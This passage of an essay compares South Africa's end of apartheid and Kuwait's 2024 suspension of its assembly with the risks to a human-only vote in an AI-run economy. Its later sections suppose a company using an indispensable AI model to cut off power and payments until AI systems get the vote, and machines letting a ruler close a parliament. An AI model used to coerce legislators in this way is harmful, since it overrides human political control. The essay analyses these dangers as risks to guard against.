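Scholars differ over how much each of these pressures mattered. In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), Elisabeth Wood gives most weight to workers and the poor, whose sustained unrest reduced profits and investment until business leaders and then politicians preferred a settlement. In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), Philip Levy thinks trade sanctions did little economic damage. He credits internal resistance, the inefficiency of apartheid and the collapse of Soviet communism, which made the African National Congress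 (ANC) seem less dangerous to white leaders. On either account, the economy's need for Black labour was essential, because employers would have lost much less from unrest among people they could do without.

President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in 1990, freed Nelson Mandela and opened negotiations. In March 1992 he asked white voters whether the negotiations should continue, and 69% said yes. The old Parliament then passed an interim constitution, and all adult South Africans could vote in April 1994. Black South Africans had no formal power to repeal the restriction, but they had made it so hard to maintain that white voters and their representatives repealed it.

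### Kuwait's citizens and their assembly

Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Citizens make up roughly a fifth of the workforce, or less if domestic workers are included, and most employed citizens work for the state. Foreigners cannot vote however long they stay, and very few can become citizens.

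Kuwait's constitution of November 1962 created a National Assembly, first elected in 1963. The emir, the hereditary ruler, appoints the prime minister and can dissolve the assembly. But the assembly's fifty elected members could reject laws, question ministers and remove them by a vote of no confidence, which gave the assembly more power than any other parliament in the Gulf. Women gained the vote in 2005. By the election of April 2024, about 835,000 people could vote, and they made up fewer than one in five residents.

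Oil supplies around 90% of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and citizens pay no income tax. Before the oil boom, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants for customs duties and loans, and the merchants used this to demand a say in government. In 1938 they briefly forced the ruler to accept an elected council. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) argues that oil income later freed the ruling family from the merchants, who largely gave up politics in return for a share of the wealth. Her account supports the link between taxes and political influence.

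The assembly's history is harder to reconcile with that link, because the emir was already rich from oil when he agreed to create the assembly. In *The Wages of Oil*, Michael Herb (2014) explains his decision by the threat from Iraq, which claimed all of Kuwait in 1961. The emir did not need his citizens' taxes, but he needed their loyalty against a much larger neighbour. His successors suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family promised to restore the constitution to win support from Kuwaitis and foreign governments, and Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in 1992.

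Kuwait's migrants never came close to winning the vote. A foreign worker who went on strike could lose his job and his right to stay, and his employer could recruit a replacement from abroad. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinian residents before the Iraqi invasion. Most left during the war or under government pressure after it, and workers from other countries took their place. The South African government had wanted to use the homelands to put its own Black workers in much the same position.

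### The suspension of 2024 and the loss of citizenship

On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved the assembly that Kuwaitis had elected five weeks earlier. He also suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years, saying that he would not let anyone use democracy to destroy the state. The suspended articles included Article 107, which requires an election within two months of a dissolution, and Article 181, which forbids anyone to suspend the constitution except under martial law.

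He and his ministers have made the laws since then. In 2025 they authorised up to 30 billion dinars (nearly $100 billion) of public debt by decree, after the assembly had blocked new borrowing for years. There was still no sign of a new election in November 2026, when the newspaper Al-Anba marked the constitution's 64th anniversary with an article, *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026), celebrating the constitution as a social contract between the ruler and the people.

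Years of deadlock between the assembly's members and the cabinet are a likely reason the emir closed the assembly in 2024. Oil revenue does not explain why he acted then, since his predecessors had similar revenue and mostly tolerated the assembly. But the revenue let him close it without fearing that taxpayers would stop paying.

Some Kuwaitis do have economic leverage. When thousands of oil workers went on strike in April 2016, production fell by more than half, though they returned after three days without winning concessions. Clerks in overstaffed ministries lack this leverage because they could stay home for a month without reducing oil production.

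The government has also reduced the number of people who could vote if the assembly returned. *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (Basir, 2026) reports that it had revoked the citizenship of 71,059 people by April 2026, though the origin of the figure is unclear. This would be nearly 5% of the present number of citizens, not counting wives and descendants who lost their nationality as a result. The government withdrew citizenship from many women who had gained it through marriage since 1987, and from people whom it accused of forgery or of holding a second nationality. Those affected in April included a former member of the assembly. In October the government revoked the citizenship of 415 more people, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026), including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, whose wealth evidently did not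 secure his place in the electorate.

On 23 August 2026 the emir took the vote away from all naturalised citizens. They could previously vote 30 years after becoming Kuwaiti but could not stand for election. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Kuwait strips naturalised citizens of voting rights* think the wider citizenship policy may be partly meant to shrink the electorate after years of political crisis. Basir reports that the government now treats the children of naturalised citizens as naturalised, so the ban could extend to people who have been Kuwaiti since birth.

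In September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced many members of the dissolved assembly to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Lower courts had given some of them suspended sentences and fines.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Black South Africans were human beings whom the state had robbed of their rights, and the end of the white monopoly was a victory for justice. Kuwait's migrants also have a strong claim to better treatment, whatever one thinks about their right to vote. Whether any AI system could have such a claim is an open question. Neither case can guide how people should defend an exclusive vote, because much of what the South African government did to defend one was a crime.

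AI systems may also never seek power. People organised the Durban strikes because they were poor and angry and wanted a different life. A system that runs a mine might have no interest in who governs the country and keep working under any electoral law. Any pressure to change the law would then have to come from the humans or companies that controlled such systems.

White South Africans had most of the money as well as all the effective votes. They kept most of their property after 1994, which made it less frightening to give up their monopoly on voting. Humans in an economy dominated by AI systems might have little besides their votes, so they would risk more by sharing them with AI systems. Kuwait's citizens are closer to that position because so much of their income comes through the state.

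The white share of South Africa's population took most of a century to fall by half, which gave several generations of politicians time to adapt. Copied AI systems could outnumber humans far sooner. Kuwait has an emir, whose office is older than the assembly and who commanded the state's forces under the constitution. A republic has no such ruler, although a president or company in control of an automated army might come to resemble one.

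### Leverage without a vote

South Africa's experience suggests that a human-only vote would be least secure if the economy could not do without particular AI systems. Suppose one company's model runs most of a country's power stations and payment networks, and the company threatens to withdraw it unless legislators let AI systems vote. The legislators are all human and free to refuse, but the country could then go weeks without electricity. They might give way to end the disruption, much as South Africa's white politicians did.

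The threat would be much weaker if the power stations could switch to another supplier's system in a day. AI systems would then be more like Kuwait's migrants, whom employers can replace. But the replacement would have to be independent, since suppliers using the same model could all fail together. A country would also need enough people who could run essential services without AI during the switch. Keeping them trained would cost money every year and might look wasteful before anyone made such a threat.

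This protection raises a moral problem if AI systems turn out to be persons. A rule that keeps them replaceable so they can never bargain would then treat them as badly as Kuwait treats its migrant workers, or worse.

### A vote for a parliament that someone can close

Kuwait's experience suggests a different danger. The rule that excluded foreigners from voting held throughout, but it did not protect citizens from the emir, and elections stopped deciding anything. A human-only rule could fail in the same way if a government funded itself by taxing AI companies and no longer needed voters' money or work.

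Taxing AI profits and sharing the money generously is therefore not enough, because whoever controls the treasury can stop the payments. Citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned shares in AI companies directly and could sell or vote them without the government's permission. But that ownership would still depend on courts, and a government that could ignore an election might also ignore a court.

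A human-only rule also leaves open which humans may vote. The South African and Kuwaiti governments both reduced their potential electorates by taking away citizenship, without giving the vote to companies or machines. A constitution that reserves the vote for humans would also need to bar the government from revoking an adult's citizenship or vote by decree.

The emir's need for loyal Kuwaitis in 1990 helped the assembly more than the constitutional articles he and his predecessors had suspended. A government that needs human soldiers and police officers to close a parliament can be deterred by the fear that some of them will refuse. That deterrent disappears once machines can guard the building and arrest the members, even if the voting laws stay the same.
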